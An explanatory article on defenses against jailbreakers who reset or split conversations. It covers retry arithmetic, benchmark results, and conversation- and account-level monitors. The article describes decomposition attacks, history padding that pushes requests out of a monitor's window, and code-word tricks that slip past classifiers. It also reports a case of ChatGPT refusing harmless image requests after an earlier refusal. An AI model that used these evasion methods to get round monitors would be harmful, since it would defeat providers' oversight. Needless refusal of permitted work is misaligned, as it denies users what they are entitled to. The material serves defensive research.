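# Cross-Session Monitoring and Memory as Defenses Against Attackers Who Can Start Over

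## Why starting over helps someone manipulating a model

Cross-session monitoring and memory are defenses that use a record of earlier conversations to protect a language model from people who try to manipulate it. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. People who look for jailbreaks often fail many times before they succeed. After a failure, they can open a new chat where the model has no record of the earlier one, but they still have the wording that failed and the reply it got. The reset advantage is what an attacker gains by starting over in this way.

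### Sessions and what carries over

A model computes each reply from its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they stay the same while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives, which in a chat includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies so far. The chat application resends all of this with every new message because the model stores nothing between replies.

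A session is one conversation, and the model can see its text until the conversation ends. When the user opens a new chat, the application starts a new list of messages and the model's weights are unchanged, so nothing carries over from the old chat. A company may train another model on some old conversations long afterwards, but this normally gives the new model no usable record of who tried what. The main exception is persistent memory, a product feature that stores notes about a user or task and gives them to the model in later sessions.

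Developers who use a model through an API have even more control. Their program sends the list of messages, so they can delete a refusal and continue from the turn before it. As in a new session, the model then has no record of the refusal, because its only record is the context.

Many of the safeguards around a model also keep no record of what they have checked. These are stateless defenses, such as a classifier that judges each request or conversation on its own. A stateful monitor uses a record of earlier requests to judge the current one.

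Attackers reset a conversation either to retry a refused request or to give each part of a task a clean context. A refused request stays in the context of the old chat, where the model and any monitor reading that chat can take it into account, but a new chat starts without it. An attacker can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests (decomposition) and put each in its own chat, so that no single conversation shows what the parts add up to. A provider could count the refusals that retrying produces, but decomposition may produce only ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Calculations about repeated attempts also do not apply to decomposition.

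### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model gives way in 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at 69 tries and reaches about 95% (1 − 0.99^300) at 300.

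A better stateless defense lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from about 300 to about 3,000. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but someone running a script mostly just has to pay for more attempts. A defender can also limit the number of attempts, n, or make later attempts harder than earlier ones. Both require some record of what the attacker has already tried.

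Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. An attacker who learns from failures raises p along the way, which can make it higher. Differences between targets make it lower. Suppose half the harmful tasks on a list succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per try, but after 300 tries at each task the attacker has succeeded at nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, so success levels off near 50% instead of 95%. Similarity between attempts can also lower it, because someone who keeps rewording a single trick is not making an independent attempt each time.

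### Measured success by number of attempts

Some recent system cards, which developers publish with each major model, report attack success rates by number of attempts. Most of these figures concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for somebody else. Because the attacker isn't the user, the figures don't measure how often users jailbreak a model, but they do show how success grows with repeated attempts.

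The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that an attacker got through 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Anthropic had switched off its protections specific to prompt injection for this test. Its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which used an earlier edition of the benchmark, includes results for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 give results for older Claude models.

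Gray Swan also supplies an automated attacker called Shade, which gets 200 attempts at each test scenario. One Shade test on Fable 5.1 used 40 coding scenarios, with an added safeguard that inspects incoming text for injected instructions. The table compares these measurements with the formula's results for the same single-try rate.

| Target | Tries | Success on one try | Formula | Measured | Source |
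|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.4% | 6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 17.8% | over 99% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, with safeguard | 200 | 2.05% (average over all tries) | 98% | 45% (18 of 40 scenarios) | Anthropic |

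Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. The gap is small at ten or fifteen tries against Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 and large at a hundred or more, as one would expect if successes are concentrated on a few weak targets. The computer-use results for Opus 5 show the same concentration. Anthropic counted five successes in 2,800 attempts with extended reasoning switched on, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

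It would be a mistake to read the scenarios that survive as safe. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade, and with the same 200 attempts and the same safeguard it broke 36 of the 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1 where the older version broke 18. Most of the scenarios that had held out were out of reach only for one attacker's stock of methods. The variety of attempts therefore matters along with their number. (The coding figures describe the product more than the new model, since a classifier diverted many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.)

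The last row of the table also shows that "attack success rate" has two meanings. In the same test, the rate against Fable 5.1 was 2.05% of attempts and 45% of scenarios. The smaller number can mislead a reader who wants to know whether a persistent attacker gets in. On its page about prompt injection defenses, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved browser safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. That is a share of attacks, so the chance that such an attacker succeeds at least once in an environment could be much higher. Anthropic calls this attacker "Best-of-N", after a 2024 technique that sends many variations of a request and keeps whichever works.

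### Extra tries or learning

An attacker might succeed more often in ten attempts than in one because they learn from the replies, or simply because they get more tries. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) separated these two effects. It studied jailbreaks by users on two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

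In one experiment, each model first received one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful behaviors from a public benchmark. Another language model then played the attacker, with up to ten attempts per behavior, reading each reply and rewriting its prompt. Success against undefended Qwen rose from 34.0% to 74.3%. The best defense tested surrounds the user's message with warnings and has the model re-read its own answer for harm before release. With this defense, success against Qwen rose from 9.7% to 45.0%, so an attacker with ten tries against the best defense did better than one with a single try against none. Success against Llama under the same defense rose only from 4.0% to 11.7%. The defense also raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding questions from 9.6% to 19.6%.

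In a repeat of the attack on Qwen, using a sample of 100 behaviors, the attacker could not see the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Attacker | Behaviors broken, no defense | Behaviors broken, best defense |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten tries, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten tries, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

About 95% of the rise without a defense, and about 81% of it with one, occurred even when the attacker read nothing. The remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Bayoumi and colleagues infer that less informative refusals would probably not help much. When they reran the visible-reply attack with a new random seed, the totals were identical, but about a quarter of the individual behaviors changed outcome, so many individual results depend on chance.

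The experiment may not have tested resets, because the paper describes each pursuit as a single conversation and doesn't make clear whether the target kept the earlier turns in its context. If it did, the attacker was persisting within a session rather than starting over, and the result is about extra attempts in general.

Other evidence suggests that attackers benefit from learning between attempts. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Reject, Remember, Retry* that attackers of several models from 2024 gained mostly by remembering failures that the target had no record of. A cap on attempts removes most of the attacker's advantage if that advantage comes mainly from the number of tries, but if it comes mainly from remembering failures, a handful of retries may already help the attacker a good deal.

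### Do resets make models' values look fragile?

Developers try to give models stable values, such as honesty and an unwillingness to help with serious harm. People often doubt that developers have succeeded because of jailbreaks. If an odd prompt can get a model to explain something it refused to explain a minute earlier, the refusal looks superficial.

This impression arguably comes partly from the conditions under which models are tested. A swindler who fails once faces a warier person the next time, if that person agrees to meet again at all. But suppose the person forgot each conversation as soon as it ended, and the swindler could return 300 times with notes on what had gone wrong. Someone who resisted 99% of approaches would then have about a 95% chance of giving in at least once, assuming the approaches were independent. An onlooker who saw only the successful attempt might conclude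 that the victim had no principles. A model and a person with equal resistance per conversation would therefore earn very different reputations, because only the model faces unlimited fresh attempts.

Two comparisons would test whether starting over helps the attacker. If it does, the success rate should be low on the first attempt compared with after many. Attackers given the same number of attempts should also succeed less often when the target, or a monitor guarding it, can use a record of earlier attempts. If a model can be manipulated on the first attempt, or just as often when it has a record of earlier ones, resets do not explain its weakness.

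The evidence on first attempts is mixed. Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one try and 63% of the time within a hundred, so most of the 63% comes from repetition. Undefended Qwen failed on a third of the behaviors with a single fixed prompt, and resets don't explain those failures. Opus 4.6 operating a computer failed 17.8% of the time on one try, which is between the two.

An attacker's first attempt can also draw on a long search done elsewhere. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had already worked well across several models, and it trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios it uses for testing. Human swindlers also practice on other people, but their next victim is a different person, whereas every session of a model runs on the same weights. In experiments by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen also worked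 when replayed once against Llama behind the same defense. Differences between models, like differences between people, give some protection that copies of one model lack. A model that remembered only its own dealings with one user would therefore still be exposed to a trick that someone else had perfected.

Much of the resistance that testers measure lies outside the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with a public attack and needed more than seven hours for the newer one. He attributed such gains to deliberate investment, for instance in separate classifiers and robustness training, and saw only a modest link with how capable a model is. His team had still broken every model it tested. Success rates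 against a complete product are therefore a poor measure of the values of the model inside it, and the rate for the model alone is a better one. In Anthropic's browser test, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 1.4% when it was behind the improved safeguards.

None of these measurements includes a condition in which the target remembers earlier attempts, so they leave the second comparison open.

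### Who keeps the record

A provider, the company that runs the model, can remember an attempt even when the model doesn't. It can keep a log for each account of what the user asked and which requests its classifiers flagged. It can then slow the account down, ban it or pass its conversations to a human reviewer. None of this reaches the model, which starts the user's next chat with an empty context.

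Persistent memory lets the model itself use the record of earlier conversations. A note that a user spent last week trying to obtain a dangerous recipe under various pretexts could change how the model interprets an innocent-sounding question today. The comparison with a person who remembers being manipulated fits only this kind of memory. But an attacker could also use the notes to influence the model's later replies, because they are based on conversations in which the attacker wrote half the text and are then added to the model's context. A provider's log largely avoids this risk.

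The provider's record and the model's notes both normally depend on linkable accounts, meaning accounts that the provider can tell belong to the same person or group. An attacker who opens a new account that nobody can connect to the old one resets both the record and the notes.

Tests of safeguards often leave out the provider's record, so its importance is easy to overlook. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had beaten strong classifiers that judge one interaction at a time. The search used hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. Anthropic likewise describes its many-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, partly because in real use "repeated attempts increase the chance of detection." That holds only if someone counts the attempts and can tell that they come from the same attacker.

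## Monitors that read one whole conversation

The smallest record a safeguard can use is the conversation in progress. A classifier that reads single messages would pass the question "and how long should I heat it for?" in any chat, but one that reads the whole conversation can connect it to what the user asked three messages earlier. This monitor is still stateless because its record ends with the chat, but it can make each session harder to exploit.

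### What the monitor receives and when it runs

A message-level filter scores how harmful the newest message or answer looks. A conversation-level monitor reads the transcript so far, including the user's earlier requests and the model's replies, and computes a new score as the transcript grows. If the model uses tools such as email or a web browser, the monitor may read their output too.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the conversations that only this second kind of monitor can catch. Let g be the risk score of a turn read alone, and G the score of the same turn read with everything before it. In these conversations, g stays below its alarm threshold at every turn, but G crosses its own threshold at least once, and the conversation as a whole breaks the rules. Decomposition within a single chat and a slow drift from a harmless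 topic to a harmful one both fit this definition.

What the monitor can stop depends on when it runs. If it runs before the model replies, a flag can prevent the answer. If it runs while the model is writing, a flag can cut the answer off. If it runs afterwards, the user has already read the answer, though the provider can still end the chat or send it to a reviewer. Timing matters more when the user has split up a task, because they may have several useful answers before any pattern appears. When a model acts through tools, a late flag may come after a step that nobody can undo, such as emailing stolen data.

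When a monitor flags a conversation, Mishra and colleagues recommend that the provider first warn the user and ask what they intend, then add obstacles such as an extra login check, then switch to a more cautious model. The provider would end the session only if the risk persisted.

### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trains the system's classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content, in this case concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

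An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past both by linking the prompt and the answer in ways that neither classifier detected. Some scattered a harmful question across pieces of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt, which the answer classifier did not receive.

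The replacement, an exchange classifier, first judges the prompt alone. As the model writes, it judges the answer in small batches, each time together with the conversation that led to it. If it flags the answer, it blocks the rest. Testers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the two separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they found only two against the exchange classifier.

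Judging answers in context raised the computing needed for the safeguards by 50%, so the final system first screens every exchange with a linear probe, which needs little computing. The probe scores each exchange by applying a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing. About 5.5% of traffic scored high enough to go on to a separate classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computing. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

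Anthropic also ran the system in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, some of which may have been real attacks. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for its original system. But the two separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues retested flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from changes other than reading prompts and answers together. These results cover only weapons questions.

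### Finding a task that a user has split into parts

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for testing monitors against decomposition. The tasks cover questions, image generation and work for agents (models that act through tools). The paper's monitor is a small general-purpose model with a carefully written instruction. After each new request, it receives all the requests so far and judges whether together they serve a harmful goal. A flag counts as a success if it comes no later than the request that makes that goal achievable.

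The best version of the monitor stopped 93% of attacks. It did better than o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and cut cost by 90% and delay by half. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made harmful goals harder to recognize, but Chen and colleagues report that their monitor remained robust. All the parts of a task were in one conversation, so the results do not cover attackers who spread them over several chats.

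Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm to compare monitors with and without the conversation history. A model simulated an agent carrying out 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones, with each harmful task split into three to thirteen requests. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that received only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, and one that received the full conversation caught 96%. Most of the harmful tasks could therefore be recognized from a single message at some point, and the history helped with most of the rest.

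A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, then among 100,000 conversations the full-history monitor would flag about 96 of the 100 attacks and nearly 10,000 harmless conversations. About 99% of its flags would be false.

Full-history monitors also tended to flag too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the task. The full-history monitor's first flag was well timed in 17% of harmful conversations, partly because the monitor often flagged the user's message just before the harmful step. A version that received the same history but judged only the agent's actions reached 43%, and the best monitor reached 50%. An early flag prevents the harm, but it may interrupt someone who has taken only preparatory steps.

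In another test, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues treat those flags as errors, since no harm followed. But a refused harmful request is worth recording for a provider that wants to count attempts, even though the flag may be a poor reason to block the conversation.

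*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Zscaler, reports a more direct test of whether it helps to relate messages to each other. The team trained a detector that summarizes each message separately and then compares the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. A version that simply averaged the summaries caught 75.6% and flagged 4.6%. But the detector receives only the latest 24 messages from both sides, so an attacker could push early requests out of range by adding enough harmless messages.

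This kind of padding does not always defeat a monitor that reads the whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues generated conversations that surrounded a harmful request with long harmless messages. Two existing classifiers that read the full transcript gave essentially all of these conversations higher risk scores than similar ones without the harmful request. The researchers' own simplest score, based partly on how far the topic had drifted, did worse than guessing.

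Detection rates can also fall sharply on unfamiliar attacks. Mishra and colleagues trained a small detector on synthetic conversations, used more synthetic conversations to set its alarm threshold, then tested it on 750 attack conversations from an existing red-team dataset. It generally scored the attacks above ordinary chats, but at that threshold it caught only 21% of the attacks and flagged 2% of the ordinary chats. A version trained without any split tasks did slightly worse than chance at ranking them. High detection rates on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well a monitor catches attackers who use a new method.

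### Steering the conversation instead of blocking it

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested a monitor called TrajSafe, which receives the dialogue at each turn and either does nothing or sends the model an instruction. The instruction might be to ask about the user's purpose, limit the answer, steer toward a safer goal or refuse. The researchers trained TrajSafe with rewards for safe outcomes and for intervening rarely.

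They compared asking for a harmful goal in one request with pursuing it over several turns. The table gives the share of conversations with a harmful result and the share of harmless conversations in which the model refused.

| Model | Harmful: one request | Harmful: several turns | Harmful: several turns with TrajSafe | Harmless refused: no monitor | Harmless refused: with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
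| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% |

Spreading a harmful goal over several turns made all three models much easier to misuse, and TrajSafe reduced the harm to about the level of a single request. Each turn with Llama took about a third longer with TrajSafe, 12.9 seconds instead of 9.6.

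TrajSafe's better results came from learning when and how to intervene, since the classifiers that Guo and colleagues used for comparison also received the whole conversation. With the most effective of these classifiers, 29.6% of harmful conversations with Llama still succeeded, and the model refused in 55.5% of harmless ones. However, a language model played the users, following written plans in a single session, and the experiment did not include people who knew about TrajSafe and tried to evade it.

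### When the history helps the defender and when it helps the attacker

The model also receives the conversation's history, and this can make it more cautious or less.

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) documents an extreme case of caution in the ChatGPT web interface, which was running GPT-5.1 in November 2025. DeVilling ran 40 chats by hand and, in 30 of them, uploaded a watermarked property photo and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked for a clean recreation of the room, which it also refused. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated images, including a coffee cup on a wooden table, and finally for a short computer program.

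ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 unrelated image requests but wrote the program every time. In ten control chats, which began with the harmless requests, it produced all 40 images. In 13 of the 30 affected chats, ChatGPT said the earlier requests had caused the block, and in four instances it suggested opening a new chat.

The control chats contained neither a refusal nor an uploaded photo, so the study can't show which of them caused the block. It tested one product, used the same prompts in the same order, and relied on one person to classify the results. It also doesn't establish whether ChatGPT marked the whole chat as suspect, an image filter kept rescanning the old exchange, or something else happened. ChatGPT's own explanations may be guesses.

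*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that models became less cautious. The study tested three open-weight models. One copy of each model played the assistant, and another played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, either specialized medical advice or weapon construction. An automated classifier labeled each assistant reply safe or unsafe.

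| Assistant's reply | Share of replies labeled safe, across models and goals |
|---|---|
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

Late in the long conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became less openly harmful, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. More aggressive requests therefore don't fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone causes it, because repeated requests and the assistant's earlier concessions build up at the same time. The study also used only two harmful goals and one automated judge, which is too few to show how common the pattern is.

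The two studies are compatible because a conversation can give a model reason to refuse or to comply. A refused request reveals what the user wants and can make the next request look suspicious. After a partial answer, the model may treat the next request as a continuation of something it has already agreed to do. The situations also differed, since DeVilling made ordinary requests and did not try to overcome the block, while the simulated users kept pressing for the same harmful goal.

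A reset erases both kinds of evidence. It helps an attacker whose last request exposed their intentions, but it sets back an attacker who has spent twenty messages winning concessions, because the model returns to its starting state, in which 85–100% of its first replies were safe. A provider could deliberately reset the context when a conversation seems to be making the model more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

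Normally, though, the attacker decides when to reset. They can abandon a chat after a refusal and continue one that is going well, so they keep the history only when it helps them. A provider could reduce this advantage by clearing the model's history, including its earlier concessions, while keeping the monitor's record of what the user had tried. That record has to outlast the session to work against someone who opens a new chat.

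## Two tests of tracking one account's history

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

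The group's software split each break-in into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. The software tracked the progress of each attack and combined results from many sessions, so the attackers had a record connecting the tasks.

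Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. One of its automated systems raised an alert, and investigators spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. Anthropic attributes the detection to the attack's "sustained nature." Neither source specifies whether the system that raised the alert compared sessions, and a long campaign also gives a stateless classifier more chances to flag something. Combining evidence across accounts more clearly helped the investigation, because the group had spread the work over many of them. Graham testified that the parts often seemed benign but together formed "a pattern of malicious behavior."

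### How decomposition works

Decomposition works because the parts of a harmful task have ordinary uses, so a model that refused them all would also refuse many harmless users. For example, a phishing kit tricks people into entering their passwords on a fake site. It needs a login page, which a web developer may also need, and code that sends email, which a shop may also need.

People planning an attack may leave such a history without trying to hide anything, simply because they need to know several things. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the attacker who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT separate questions about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

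Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much separate sessions help attackers. They gave nine models the same divided tasks in three ways: all in one prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or with each part in a new session. The goals were a phishing kit and a homemade incendiary weapon. Success meant meeting at least half the items on a checklist, so it did not require a finished product. Across 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% in separate sessions. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures in separate sessions. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

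Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the espionage group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Iranian group built malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine in ten of its openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work among later, smaller sessions. A weapons team in Yemen split up its work on rocket guidance software so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic chose these cases for being notable, and only from operations it found, so they don't show how common decomposition is or how often it goes unnoticed.

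A provider has a particular difficulty when an attacker collects answers from a chatbot and combines them elsewhere. Only the attacker has the finished product, so the provider must reconstruct it from its logs. Isak and Dressman contrast this with an attacker who plants a security flaw in a shared program through a series of innocent-looking changes, where a reviewer can at least inspect the finished program.

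### A benchmark for stateful defenses

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, around an attacker who uses a weak model that complies with any request and a strong model that refuses harmful ones. The weak model divides a harmful question into parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses those answers to solve the original question.

The misuse rate, r, is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes correctly. The benchmark measures how much the strong model adds, which the paper calls uplift:

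uplift = r(attack) − r(weak model alone).

A test question is useful here only if the attacker needs the strong model and has a reason to hide the request. Each question therefore had to meet three criteria:

- Weak models fail it, getting it wrong in at least four of five runs. Otherwise the attacker could manage without the strong model.
- A safety-trained model refuses it. Otherwise the attacker could ask openly. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, an established set about knowledge relevant to weapons, so that set cannot test concealment.
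- Strong models that are willing to answer can solve it. Three such models had to agree on the answer. Their agreement stands in for an expert's answer key, so some of the accepted answers may be wrong.

GPT-4.1 generated several thousand candidate questions by rewriting WMDP questions to be more dangerous. Only 50 biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions were kept. The table gives misuse rates on the biology questions for four of the seven strong models tested. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

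| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25% and the rates overstate how much the attacker learned. Refusals score zero, which is why two of the direct rates are below chance. Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which almost never answered the original questions but answered 48.3% of the parts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, jailbreaks did better.

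The improved attack used a weak model that the researchers had trained on only 700 harmless examples to divide questions. An attacker could therefore train such a model without sending anyone a suspicious request.

The uplift also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. The attacker in the table used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that did little better than guessing. When Brown and colleagues replaced it with the much larger Qwen3-235B, the attacker scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help. A monitor at one provider therefore protects less as freely available models improve.

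### What the stored requests revealed

To test detection, Brown and colleagues split their own questions and ordinary WMDP questions into parts, counting the parts of their own questions as harmful and the WMDP parts as harmless. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

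Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 when it read the divided questions one part at a time. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. After the same training, it scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreak prompts, so the divided questions were still harder to detect.

The next defenses evaluated users instead of individual prompts. In the simplest one, a classifier read as many of a user's most recent requests as it could take in. This worked when a large share of the requests were harmful but failed when the attacker padded the history with harmless ones.

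Brown and colleagues then tried keeping a buffer of up to 30 requests per user, made up of the most suspicious requests in the user's whole history instead of the most recent ones. The trained Llama Guard scored each request, and a classifier evaluated the user based on the buffer's contents. If it flagged the user, the system would deny their later requests. The simulated histories contained between 10 and 400 requests.

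The buffer raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. The user's history therefore helped the more capable judge considerably. But the buffer works only if the harmful parts look at least slightly worse than the user's other requests, and good decomposition removes that difference.

The results at practical alarm settings are much less encouraging. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 90% of attackers, only 13–19% of the buffer's flags were correct. The paper's table reports the share of flags that were wrong as a "false positive rate", a term that normally means the share of harmless users flagged. The figures barely change when the alarm has to catch 99% of attackers, or when harmful requests fall from one in ten to one in 4,000. A detector that flagged almost everyone would produce the same pattern if about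 one in six simulated users were an attacker. One cannot rule this out without knowing the actual proportion of attackers, so the AUC figures are better evidence that the buffer helps.

### Magnet's record of capabilities

Brown and colleagues' classifier looks for a pattern of misuse in what a user has asked. Isak and Dressman propose recording what the user has obtained. They argue that intent is a poor thing to track because an attacker can easily disguise it in the prompt as homework or security research. The login page or working code that the model supplies is harder to disguise.

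Their detector, Magnet, relies on a list that experts write in advance. For each kind of attack, the list gives the capabilities it requires. Phishing might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks the listed capabilities that they supplied. The result for session j is a row of ones and zeros, v_j. The user's inventory, V, combines the rows:

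V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n.

An entry in V is 1 if any session supplied that capability. Suppose an attack needs four capabilities. A user's first session gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the second gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and the third repeats the first. The inventory is then (1, 0, 1, 0), or two of the four. The provider chooses what fraction of the list triggers a flag, and each flag comes with a readable explanation of which components of which attack the user now has. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing, and no later session can change a 1 back to 0.

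Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. One judged each session alone. The other compressed the user's history, an approach they took from Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026). This detector kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks and asked a model for one verdict on all of them. All three detectors used Gemini 3.5 Flash to make their judgments.

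The test used 336 cases. The paper gives no false positive rate, but it describes the cases as balanced. Its percentages match 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, with 3, 7 and 6 of the harmless cases wrongly flagged. The last column of the table and Magnet's share of correct flags are calculated from those counts.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
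| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 3.6% |

Both detectors that used the whole history caught far more attacks than the one that judged sessions separately. Magnet caught 126, and the detector that used the compressed history caught 121.

The high share of correct flags would fall in real traffic, where attackers are rare. If one user in a thousand were an attacker, about 98% of Magnet's flags would be wrong. Six false flags are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Isak and Dressman rank the detectors by F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for misuse monitoring because it changes with the proportion of attacks in the test.

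### Why compression can fail

Isak and Dressman object to compression because nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking message will matter. A login page, for example, becomes incriminating only when the same user later obtains the other parts of a phishing kit. A detector that discards messages as it goes may already have dropped the page, and a single verdict on the remaining messages does not show which parts of the kit the user has.

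The detectors' performance changed little as the researchers added more ordinary sessions. Copies of a suspicious session did more damage, because they could fill the 20 places and push out messages from other stages of the attack. The judge would then see one component many times and miss the rest.

| Copies of one attack session | Attacks caught, compressed history | Attacks caught, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
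| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
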